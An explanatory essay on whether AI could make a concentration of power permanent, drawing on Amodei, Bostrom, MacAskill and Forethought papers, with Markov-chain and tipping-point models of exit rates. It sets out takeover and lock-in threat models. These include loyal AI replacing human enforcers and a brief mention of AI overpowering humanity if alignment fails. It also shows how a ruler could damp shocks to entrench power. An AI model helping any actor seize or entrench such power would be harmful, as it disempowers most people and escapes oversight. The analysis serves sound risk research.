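# Could AI make a concentration of power irreversible?

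## The question and its background

Artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work that people now do, including the work of soldiers, police officers, tax inspectors and clerks. Some researchers fear that a small group in control of such systems could rule a country, or the whole world, without much cooperation from anyone else, and could then stay in power permanently. Most past rulers also wanted to stay in power, but sooner or later their officers deserted them, crowds filled the streets, an heir wanted something different, or a foreign army arrived. These researchers fear that AI could prevent such events from ending or changing a regime. The extreme case is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave.

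Power today is very unequal, but many people and institutions still hold some of it. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world economic output and no company as much as 1%. Large undertakings also need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organisation has to convince its staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable, whereas an AI workforce would not need convincing. Hadshar does not treat extreme concentration as inevitable. The number of leading AI companies could grow sharply, giving many actors equally strong models, and runaway progress at one company might peter out and let the others catch up. Even a successful coup would capture only one institution, and no institution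 today makes all the important decisions.

### Terms and present conditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, defines it as AI that performs at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher standard. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies matters as much as the intelligence for who can rule, because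 a state consists largely of people doing ordinary jobs, and a ruler who wanted to replace them would need many copies. Such a ruler would also need machines that can act in the physical world, which neither definition requires, although Amodei's system can operate robots where they exist.

AI has moved quickly towards this level. In a follow-up essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that they made similar gains in mathematics, biology, law and other fields. Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview was good enough at cyberattacks to put banks and critical infrastructure at risk.

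Alignment is the problem of getting AI to reliably do what its controllers intend. Much writing on AI safety is about failing to solve this problem, which might end with AI systems overpowering humanity. Concentrated human power is a separate danger, and solving alignment could make it worse, because a ruler can safely replace an army with AI only if the AI obeys. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as a risk in its own right.

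A common way to classify governments comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which bases its data on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive, the president or government that runs the state. An electoral autocracy holds such elections but falls short on freedom of expression and association, or on the fairness of the vote. An electoral democracy meets those standards. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

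Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies held 74% of the world's people, about six billion, up from 50% in 2005. Several countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, and the population share depends heavily on a few very populous countries, above all India and China. The totals for a single year also can't show whether the same countries will stay autocratic for centuries or some autocracies will fall as others arise. Only 36 countries were democracies fifty years ago, and the wave of democratization that began in Portugal in 1974 turned many dictatorships into democracies, so many autocracies have proved reversible so far.

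### Extreme power concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the researchers Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who described power as the probability that one actor in a relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Their definition covers money, armies and control over information.

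A definition proposed in 2026 describes extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets a single actor or small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

The first is the acquisition of power. One company or country might build a lead in AI gradually, or gain one suddenly if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Someone might also hack or seize systems that others built. Control of AI hardware is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Equal access to AI would not guarantee equal gains, because a government with a secret police can do things with a model that its citizens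 cannot.

The definition's second requirement is disempowerment of the majority. The actor must actually deprive most people of their say, whether through repression, economic dependence, force, or control over what they know and believe, because power that nobody uses against others does no harm of this kind.

The third part, structural entrenchment, is where the question of permanence lies. Stead and Hobbs describe five mechanisms, most of which remove something that has limited rulers or brought them down:

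- Heads of state have needed a ruling coalition, the officers, officials and allies whose cooperation keeps a ruler in power. Loyal AI systems could carry out orders in its place.
- Ordinary people have had leverage through their labour, their spending and their service in the armed forces. Automation could make each of these redundant.
- Economic or military pressure from rivals has often triggered a change of leader. A lead in AI that feeds on itself could put one side beyond such pressure.
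- Leaders die, and societies change their minds. Values built into AI systems might outlast both kinds of change.
- A society could come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not do without the systems that hold it down.

One difficulty with the definition is that it counts only irreversible cases as extreme power concentration. A brutal AI-run dictatorship that collapsed after eighty years would therefore never have qualified, though nobody living under it in year ten could have known that. People can observe that a regime has not yet ended and that certain ways of ending it are no longer available, but they can only infer that it cannot be reversed.

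### How the idea developed

The worry predates today's AI. In a draft quoted on the economics site Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether it was luck that totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, had mostly been short-lived. He argued that such a state lasts only if its next leaders believe in it as the founders did. But while freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall dangerously behind. Technology that solves the problem of succession could remove this dilemma, and so could a world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from. The finished chapter, Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), appeared in a volume on global catastrophic risks. On Econlib (2008), he repeated its estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within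 a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He presented the number as a guess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton need not be a tyranny; a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom thought one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could stop internal challengers from emerging. A bad singleton, he added, would have no neighbours and so would escape the pressures that a bad state faces today: competitors overtake or invade it, its people emigrate, foreign technology reaches it, and happier societies nearby supply a model for reform or revolution.

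In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes three kinds of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They are extinction, a collapse without recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form that it cannot escape. He divides these dystopias by whether nobody, some or most of the people living in them want them. Permanent rule by a small group against the wishes of the rest belongs to the middle kind, the enforced dystopia. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known depiction of an enforced dystopia.

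William MacAskill, also a philosopher, shifted attention from rulers to values. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. Lock-in is an event that settles some important feature of the long-term future that had been open. In value lock-in, that feature is the values that guide civilisation. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called the claims behind the comparison contentious, including the claims that society is plastic now and that history runs from early plasticity to later rigidity. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 Forethought paper, MacAskill wrote that he was not confident lock-in events would occur. He nonetheless expected the variance in how good or bad the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than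 human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Amodei's January 2026 essay brought the worry back to governments and the near term. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often balk at the worst of them. Amodei argued that AI would remove this limit. He named four tools that together could produce a totalitarian state that people cannot escape: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could read all the world's electronic communications, propaganda that an AI companion tailors to one person over years, and strategic advice better than any human adviser's. Amodei has a stake in the question, since his company builds the technology and supplies it to American defence and intelligence agencies, although he listed AI companies among the dangerous actors. He also wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

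Caplan and Bostrom both saw rival states as a safeguard, but Amodei thinks a world of several AI powers, none able to defeat the others, could still consist of autocratic blocs whose populations have no means of revolt. These views are partly compatible, because Caplan's safeguard depends on future leaders having to learn from abroad and losing their faith as they do. If AI systems did the learning, a state might keep pace with its rivals without exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas. Rivals might still threaten it by force or economic pressure.

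### The argument in steps

Put together, these writings yield an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. **AI can remove a ruler's dependence on people.** Machines would do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, so that mutiny and refusal would lose their force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes the point for strikes and civil disobedience after a coup.
2. **AI can hold values fixed.** The aims of those in power would survive the death of leaders and the slow change of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defend a version of this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*.
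3. **A ruler with AI can suppress challenges from outside.** Rival states could neither conquer the order nor outcompete it, and their example could not undermine it.
4. **Therefore the exit rate could fall to nearly zero.** The exit rate is the chance per year that a condition which still holds comes to an end.

The conclusion needs all three premises. When separate causes can each end a dictatorship, their yearly chances roughly add up, as long as they are small. In an invented example, a dictatorship faces a 2% chance each year that insiders or crowds overthrow the ruler, a 1% chance that a successor dismantles the system, and a 1% chance that foreign pressure brings it down. The total is about 4% a year, so such a dictatorship lasts 25 years on average. If AI eliminated the first risk to the regime, the total would fall to 2% and the average would rise to 50 years. That would be grim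 for the people living under it, but far from permanent, because the total can't fall below the largest yearly chance that remains.

Another premise, left unstated, is that the three routes are the only ones. A pandemic, a failure in the AI systems or a quarrel among the few people still in charge might end an order that had no dissidents or rivals left. The premises must also keep holding over time. A ruler who is secure against every challenge in the first decade must be just as secure in the hundredth, against technologies and circumstances that nobody foresaw.

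## Absorbing states and states that merely last

Whether a concentration of power is irreversible depends on the chance that it ends, and the simplest tool for working with such chances is a Markov chain. It models a system that moves step by step between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, defines a state as absorbing if a system in it stays there with probability 1 at every step. In its example, a man wanders at random between street corners until he reaches his home or a bar, where he stays.

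The table below does the same for politics, with invented numbers. Each row gives the chances that a world in the state on the left will be in each possible state a year later. In plural politics, several groups hold real power and can replace one another.

| State this year | Plural politics next year | Concentrated power next year | Extinction next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural politics | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
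| Concentrated power | 4% | 95.9% | 0.1% |
| Extinction | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only extinction is absorbing here. The textbook also shows how to compute the average time a system spends in each of the other states before absorption. One subtracts the part of the table that covers those states (Q) from the identity matrix (I) and inverts the result, which gives N = (I − Q)⁻¹. A world that begins with plural politics spends an average of 804 years in that condition and 196 under concentrated power before extinction.

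If AI cuts the yearly chance of a return to plural politics from 4% to 0.07%, the averages change to 145 years of plural politics and 855 of concentrated power. If the chance falls to exactly zero, they become 91 and 909. So making a return rare does nearly all of the damage that making it impossible would.

Even if the chance of returning to plural politics were zero, concentrated power in this table would not be absorbing, because the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would remain. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a philosophy paper on whether people today can predictably improve the far future, calls such interruptions "exogenous nullifying events". Examples include a self-destructive war, a lethal pathogen and a cosmic catastrophe.

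### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Writers who call a concentration of power irreversible may mean any of four things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The strongest claim is that a concentration of power would be permanent, with an exit rate of exactly zero. Hardly anyone defends this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that institutions built on AGI could last for millions and plausibly trillions of years, but they make exceptions for alien civilisations and the eventual end of usable resources. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. These writers disagree about a near-absorbing state, which can end but has so small a yearly chance of ending that it should outlast any horizon people plan for.

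A third meaning is that reversing the condition would take great effort or do great harm. That doesn't determine how likely reversal is. If only a civil war could remove a dictatorship, reversal would be terribly destructive, but if such wars came and succeeded once every 25 years on average, the exit rate would still be 4% a year. A decree that a ruler could revoke in a minute, with no effort or harm, might stand for centuries.

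A condition may be irreversible only for people out of power. Finnveden and colleagues describe arrangements that are stable "in the face of everything but" certain people's decisions. In the chain, a ruler's change of mind is an exit like any other. If each ruler in a line had a 1% chance per year of giving up power, the order would last a century on average, even though its subjects could not end it. MacAskill grants in his Forethought paper that a world dictator might later cede power. He doesn't count on it, because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument and because the people who win such a position are, he expects, more sadistic and narcissistic than average.

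### Half-lives

If the exit rate h stays constant, the chance that a condition is still in place after t years is about e^(−ht). This chance falls to one half after ln 2 / h years (roughly 0.69 / h), which is the half-life. At an exit rate of 4% a year, the half-life is about 17 years, shorter than the 25-year average lifetime because a few very long-lived cases pull the average up.

| Exit rate per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Reduction from 4% |
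|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 years | 2% | practically zero | none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.005% | 4-fold |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% | 50% | 58-fold |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.93% | 58,000-fold |

The 4% exit rate is a round number for illustration, and measured rates depend on the kind of regime and how exits are defined. But a moderately different starting rate would not much change the reduction needed. AI would have to cut the exit rate by nearly two orders of magnitude for a half-life of a thousand years, and by nearly five for a million years. If AI cut the rate only to a quarter of its starting value, the regime would still probably end within a century.

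The total yearly risk to a regime cannot be lower than the largest risk that remains, so a 0.1% yearly chance of a ruinous nuclear war or engineered pandemic would by itself keep the regime's half-life below 700 years.

*Until the stars burn out*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies this arithmetic to conditions that an AGI sets out to maintain indefinitely. A condition with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year would last 999,999 years on average. The post roughly estimates the true chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, with only about 50% confidence. The 1 in 100,000 figure comes from the 99.999% reliability that engineers aim for in telephone and computer systems. This is a weak basis, as the post acknowledges, because that target limits yearly downtime and doesn't estimate the chance of permanent failure.

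The post's division of exits into two kinds, those caused by catastrophe and those caused by flexibility, is more useful. A more capable AI should be better at preventing catastrophes, but it might also be readier to end an arrangement that no longer served its goals, so greater intelligence need not make exits rarer overall. Similarly, a human ruler with excellent AI advisers might be convinced by them that some other arrangement was preferable.

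### Is entry only a matter of time?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state should expect to end up in one eventually. If concentrated power were absorbing, even a small yearly chance of entering it might therefore seem to settle humanity's fate. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that societies that oppose lock-in keep getting new chances to become societies that favour it, whereas a few years under a government that favours it could be enough to make lock-in indefinite. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, compares the process to a golf ball that rolls about at random until it drops into a hole. He notes that the ball may never reach the hole, or that something may easily knock it out again.

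If the chances of moving between states are fixed, and the system can reach an absorbing state from wherever it is, it will eventually enter one with probability 1. LibreTexts proves this by showing that, for some number of steps m, the chance of not yet having been absorbed is at most p, a number below 1, whatever the starting point. After 2m steps that chance is at most p², after 3m steps p³, and so on towards zero. With a 1% chance of entry each year, a world has a 37% chance of staying out for a century, 0.7% for five centuries and 0.004% for a thousand years.

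The yearly chance of entering an absorbing state may change over time, however, and entry is then certain only if the yearly chances add up without limit. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and shrinks by 2% of its value every year after that, to 0.98%, then 0.96%, and so on. Over an endless future, these chances add up to 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of ever entering is about 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. That leaves about a 61% chance of never entering, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero.

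Entry into an absorbing state can also be certain but take extremely long. If the chance of entry is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, the sum of these chances grows without limit, so entry is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the overall chance of having entered would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, far longer than any star will shine. Knowing that entry is certain is therefore of little use without an estimate of the entry rate and how quickly it is changing.

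Better constitutions, arms control or wider access to AI might make the chance of entering a stable state shrink over time. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society in which stable states have become permanently unlikely has already stabilised something. That seems right, but it makes the argument much less worrying, because what eventually becomes stable could be a safeguard against tyranny.

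### Several absorbing states

Suppose the world could also enter a benign absorbing state. Finnveden and colleagues sketch a candidate, an institution that can be changed only by a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Suppose also that a world with plural politics has a 2% yearly chance of entering this state, a 1% chance of entering permanent concentrated power and a 0.1% chance of extinction. It then leaves plural politics at a total rate of 3.1% a year, after 32 years on average. The probability of each outcome is its yearly rate divided by that total, which gives 65% for the benign state, 32% for concentrated power and 3% for extinction.

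Absorption is certain in this example, but the worst outcomes are avoidable. Halving the rate of entry into concentrated power lowers the chance of ending there from 32% to 19%, and doubling the rate of entry into the benign state lowers it to 20%. An argument that some lock-in is inevitable therefore doesn't establish how likely a dictatorship is.

When there are intermediate steps, the starting point also matters. In the textbook's example, the home and the bar are four blocks apart. A man who starts one block from home has a 3/4 chance of ending there, while one who starts in the middle has an even chance. A country that has already lost its independent courts may likewise be closer to one end state than its neighbours are, even if the same forces act on all of them.

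A benign state also changes the value of preventing a takeover. Tarsney points out that an attempt to make a lasting difference succeeds only if the good condition lasts once people have secured it and the bad one would have lasted without their effort. In the first table, plural politics survives for only 91 years on average. Preventing one permanent dictatorship in that world would give people about a lifetime of freedom, or far more if they used the time to reach a condition that protects itself.

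### Exit rates that keep falling

The same calculation applies to leaving a state as to entering it. If an order has a 4% chance of ending in its first year, and that chance falls by 2% of its value each year, the order has about a 13% chance of never ending. It is never an absorbing state in the textbook sense, because its chance of ending in any given year is always above zero, but it could still last forever.

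Rulers would not need perfect security at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant actor could first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to extend its expected lifespan to centuries. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government very probably keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. Power could therefore become irreversibly concentrated long before the technology for permanent rule exists.

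But doubling the period each time is not quite enough for permanence. If "very probably" means 90% at every stage, the chance of surviving n stages is 0.9 to the power n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the government will eventually fall. To have a chance of lasting forever, the leaders must make the risk of failure per stage shrink quickly enough that the risks have a finite sum. The eventual fall is little comfort on a human timescale, because a government that passed each stage with 90% probability would have roughly even odds of surviving for a thousand years and a 12% chance of lasting more than ten million.

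### When no exit has occurred

If AI-run dictatorships arose and none of them fell, that record would only put an upper limit on the rate at which such regimes end. It would not show that they are permanent. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods in that field, explains that the absence of cases does not prove that the drug is harmless. If none of n patients suffers the effect, and n is greater than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

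If the yearly exit rate is h, the chance of seeing no exits in n regime-years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on h of about 3/n. Twenty dictatorships watched for 15 years each make 300 regime-years, so a record with no exits would still be consistent with an exit rate of 1%, or a half-life of 69 years. Lowering the limit to 0.07%, which corresponds to a half-life of a thousand years, would take about 4,300 regime-years without an exit, and a half-life of a million years would take 4.3 million.

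A single world government would supply only one regime-year of data per year. After fifty years without an exit, the upper limit on its annual exit rate would be 6%, too high to rule out the 4% rate of an ordinary dictatorship. About one in eight such dictatorships would last fifty years by luck.

The rule also assumes that each regime-year is an independent trial with the same exit rate. If twenty dictatorships all relied on one AI system, a single flaw could bring them all down, so their 300 combined years of survival would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent years. A quiet period under the founding ruler would also be weak evidence about the risk of collapse when that ruler dies. Anyone who claims that a regime has become near-absorbing therefore has to show which causes of collapse it has removed and how completely.

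### Rival definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues quote this definition but use a different one. They consider a feature of the long-run future locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has seen how millions of civilisations like ours turned out but still has to treat things like the weather as random.

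Under Ord's definition, it is unclear whether a society is locked in if its ruler could restore elections with a single order but never will. The ruler's subjects would find change almost impossible, but the ruler would find it easy, so the answer depends on whose abilities count. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the definition for this reason, and they add that the question is even harder when someone has built the powerful agents, such as AI systems, to dislike certain changes. MacAskill agrees with them, and he considers rulers who could change course but won't to be among the central cases that the term "lock-in" should cover.

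Finnveden and colleagues define the society as locked in if the well-informed observer could have predicted the ruler's refusal. A ruler who never changes course has therefore not necessarily locked anything in. One ruler may be so fixed in purpose that the chance of a change of heart is negligible, while another may have a 1% chance of one each year and happen to die before it occurs. Only the first has locked anything in, even though their biographies could look identical.

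Their definition, they admit, does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument. MacAskill notes that there is no clear threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it. The definition also covers more than permanent rule. Karnofsky describes a future in which nobody is in charge, but military competition predictably fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings. Uncertainty about the long run would collapse in that future without any concentration of power.

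The reverse can happen too. A dynasty might become impossible to remove while its aims changed sharply from one heir to the next, so how it would use its power would remain open.

Ord makes a useful point that a civilisation can get "locked into a bad set of futures". It could still move around within that set, just as a Markov chain can keep moving among a group of states it can never leave. Dictators could overthrow one another for a thousand years, for example, without power ever returning to the public. The exit rate from dictatorship would then be zero even though each dictator was soon replaced, so short-lived dictators are weak evidence against permanent dictatorship.

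### A locked country and a locked world

Whether a concentration of power counts as irreversible depends as much on whether we consider one country or the whole world as on how we define the term. A government might remove every internal threat and still fall to foreign armies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. MacAskill thinks that individual countries could use AGI to lock in their own institutions, but he argues that this would last indefinitely only if the country later became the global hegemon or kept a stable share of world power.

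A small yearly chance of recovery can make it far less likely that the whole world is under concentrated power at a given time. In a hypothetical world of ten blocs, each with an independent 1% chance per year of falling under concentrated power, the chance that at least one falls within a decade is 63%. If no bloc can ever recover, the chance that all ten are locked in is about 1% after a century and 94% after five centuries. If each fallen bloc instead has a 4% chance per year of recovering, every bloc spends about a fifth of its time under concentrated power in the long run, and the chance that all ten are in that state at any given moment is about one in ten million.

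Real blocs are not independent. The fall of one dictatorship can encourage revolts in others, which would make a locked world less likely than these figures suggest. Conquest could make a locked world more likely, because a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic superiority, could impose its order on the other nine blocs at once. It might take only one country locking itself in and then outgrowing the rest.

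## Tipping points and recovery in resilience theory

Resilience theory studies why one condition ends easily while another holds for centuries, which exit rates don't explain. Ecologists have worked on this question since the 1970s because lakes, forests and fisheries sometimes collapse and stay collapsed after people remove the cause. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists finance, poverty traps and voting among the other subjects to which researchers have applied the same mathematics.

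### Calm and resilience

Resilience theory began with *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973), which distinguished two properties that ecologists had often treated as one. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb while the relationships between its parts persist.

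A system can have high resilience and low stability, or the reverse. The spruce budworm, a forest insect of eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare in between. Each outbreak killed most of the mature balsam fir, making room for spruce and birch that the fir would otherwise have crowded out. Young fir then grew back and fed the next outbreak. The forest was highly unstable, yet all these species persisted. The trout fishery of Lake Michigan looked far healthier. It yielded about six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, and catches rose for four years before the fish collapsed to near extinction by the 1950s. Holling argues that decades of fishing had used up the population's resilience without any obvious sign, so that small extra losses to an invading predator, the sea lamprey, were enough to cause the collapse.

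Calm is therefore poor evidence that a regime will last. A democracy that votes out its government every few years is unstable in Holling's sense but may be very resilient. The stability of a dictatorship with quiet streets is little guide to how large a shock would bring it down.

Ecologists often illustrate resilience with a ball in a landscape of valleys. Each valley is a basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which the system returns to the same stable state. Holling proposed measuring resilience by the size of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim. Sustained pressure can make a valley shallower until it disappears, and the ball then rolls into another one. The level of pressure at which this happens is a tipping point. Ecologists call the move a regime shift, though "regime" here does not refer to a government.

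### A worked model

The following equation is about the simplest that has two basins:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Let x stand for how widely power is spread, with positive values when many groups hold power and negative values when few do. The number a is outside pressure, which is positive when it favours a wide spread and negative when it favours concentration. The equation gives the rate at which x changes. Its middle term represents how each condition reinforces itself. Groups that hold power can defend one another's share, while a ruler who holds most of it can use it to take more. The term −x³ limits both processes.

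Without outside pressure, the system rests at x = 1 or x = −1. It can also balance at x = 0, but the slightest push sends it away, so this point is the ridge between the basins. Near x = 1, a small disturbance shrinks as e^(−2t), so the rate of return is 2. Resilience is measured by the distance to the ridge, which is 1. If every process in the system ran at a tenth of the speed, recovery would take ten times as long, but the distance to the ridge would stay the same.

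The system rests wherever a = x³ − x. Suppose the pressure slowly turns against plural politics, so that a falls. The upper resting point then moves down and the ridge moves up, until they meet at the local minimum of x³ − x. The slope there, 3x² − 1, is zero, so x = 1/√3, or about 0.577, and a is about −0.385. If a falls any further, the upper basin no longer exists. The table shows the system as the pressure worsens, eases and finally reverses.

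| Outside pressure a | Where the system rests (x) | Position of the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | none |
| −0.20 | −1.09 | 0.21 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| +0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 |
| +0.39 | 1.16 | none |

As a falls from 0 to −0.30, the spread of power declines by only a fifth, but the distance to the ridge shrinks by more than half. The speed of return also falls, from 2 to about 0.86, an effect known as critical slowing down. Slightly stronger pressure then causes collapse. When the pressure returns to zero, the system stays at −1, and it recovers only once a passes +0.385. This is called hysteresis, which means that removing the cause of a change isn't enough to undo it. If a war or an economic crisis let a small group seize power, the end of the crisis may not restore plural politics, and restoring it may take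 about as hard a push in the opposite direction.

Collapse takes time, however. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that quick action can save a system that has passed its tipping point but has not yet moved far, as researchers have stressed for coral reefs. In the model, if the pressure drops suddenly from 0 to −0.45, x takes about seven units of time to fall from 1 to 0, spending most of that time near 0.6. Removing the pressure during that period lets the system climb back to 1, but if the pressure is removed a little later, the system ends up at −1.

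The pace of change can matter as well as its size. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that adapt to a slow change but tip when the same change happens quickly. The cubic model is too simple to behave this way, but political institutions might. For example, a country could perhaps adjust its laws and armed forces to AI over forty years but not over four.

### How shocks set the exit rate

With a held at zero and no shocks, a system at −1 would stay there forever, and concentrated power would be an absorbing state. But real systems receive shocks, so in every short interval dt we give the model a random push in either direction, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s√dt. Most pushes do little, but occasionally a run of them in the same direction carries the system over the ridge.

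How long that takes depends on the depth of the valley. The equation's landscape is V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − ax. With a = 0, the two valley floors are at a height of −1/4 and the ridge is at a height of 0, so the barrier is 1/4 high. According to Hastings and colleagues, when noise is weak, the logarithm of the average wait grows as twice the barrier height divided by s². Here that is 0.5/s², so the average wait grows as exp(0.5/s²).

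With s = 0.5 this factor is e², about 7.4. With s = 0.25 it is e⁸, about 2,980. Halving the shocks has made the wait about 400 times longer, and halving them again would multiply it by a further 26 billion. (The rule is only approximate at s = 0.5, where the shocks are large for the size of the barrier.)

If shocks of size 0.5 gave a dictatorship an exit rate of 4% a year, shocks half that size would give it a rate of about 0.01% a year, or a half-life of roughly 7,000 years. A half-life of a thousand years requires a 58-fold cut in the exit rate, which in this model takes shocks that are only 43% smaller. Shocks that are 61% smaller give a half-life of a million years. A ruler could therefore make the dictatorship last far longer by moderately weakening all shocks, without having to prevent every one.

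Steady pressure lengthens the wait further. Setting a = −0.2 raises the barrier around concentrated power from 0.25 to 0.48, which makes the wait about 1,500 times longer at s = 0.25. But the wait is finite as long as there are any shocks, so damping can make concentrated power near-absorbing but not absorbing. Hastings and colleagues describe the long-run behaviour of such systems as a succession of alternating stable states.

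Real rulers might gain less from damping than this model suggests, for two reasons. First, the exponential rule assumes that shocks follow a bell curve, in which very large ones are extremely rare. Hastings and colleagues explain that the rule fails when large shocks are more common, because a single one can then throw the system straight into the other basin. If shocks twice as large are a quarter as common, halving the size of every shock makes the wait only about four times longer, instead of 400 times. Political shocks include world wars and pandemics, which probably fit this pattern better than the bell curve. Second, several smaller shocks can add up if each arrives before the system has recovered from the last. The speed of recovery then affects survival, so Holling's two properties are not always independent.

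The other reason is that damping the shocks may also lower the barrier. Holling warned that managers who hold a fishery to a steady maximum yield can destroy its ability to absorb a rare event. On cattle ranges in the western United States, grazing and fire prevention similarly combined to let shrubs and trees such as mesquite replace grass. If halving the size of the shocks also cut the barrier to a quarter of its height, the two effects would cancel and the dictatorship would last no longer than before. A police force that stops every small protest might remove a threat to the ruler, or the warnings that would have led the ruler to correct a mistake. We can't determine which from the model, and the answer may differ between governments.

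### How often ecosystems recover

The mathematics shows that a system can get stuck, but only field evidence can show how often this happens. Holling's own cases were discouraging. Before 1930, people heavily fished the sturgeon of the Great Lakes, the herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron. All three populations crashed, and none showed any sign of returning to its former level after fishing eased. Late maturity explains why the sturgeon were slow to recover, but not the other two. In Windermere, an English lake, an experiment that began in 1939 drastically reduced the perch. Removal stopped in the lake's northern basin in 1947, but perch numbers there had still not recovered when Holling wrote. On the overgrown cattle ranges, a 17-year experiment found that removing the cattle did not bring back the grass, because the trees were by then taking the water and had to be removed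 too.

Polluted lakes did better, improving gradually where towns diverted their sewage, though nutrients stored in the mud on the lake bed slowed the process. Shallow lakes are the textbook example of a system with two alternative states, clear water and turbid water. Rocha and colleagues report that managers have restored some turbid lakes by reducing the inflow of nutrients, dredging out the mud or changing the mix of animals and plants. Ditches and ponds can change even faster. *Submerged to Floating Plants* (Nolzen, 2011) describes how floating weeds take over such waters within weeks or months by shading out the plants below. Workers can reverse the change by harvesting the weeds if some submerged plants survive and nutrient levels are not too high. The more nutrients the water contains, the more weed they have to remove.

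Tropical vegetation is an example of hysteresis. Rocha and colleagues cite observational studies in which forest turns to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 mm a year, but savanna turns back to forest only when rainfall rises to about 2,000 mm. At 1,800 mm, a landscape can be either forest or savanna, depending on which it was before.

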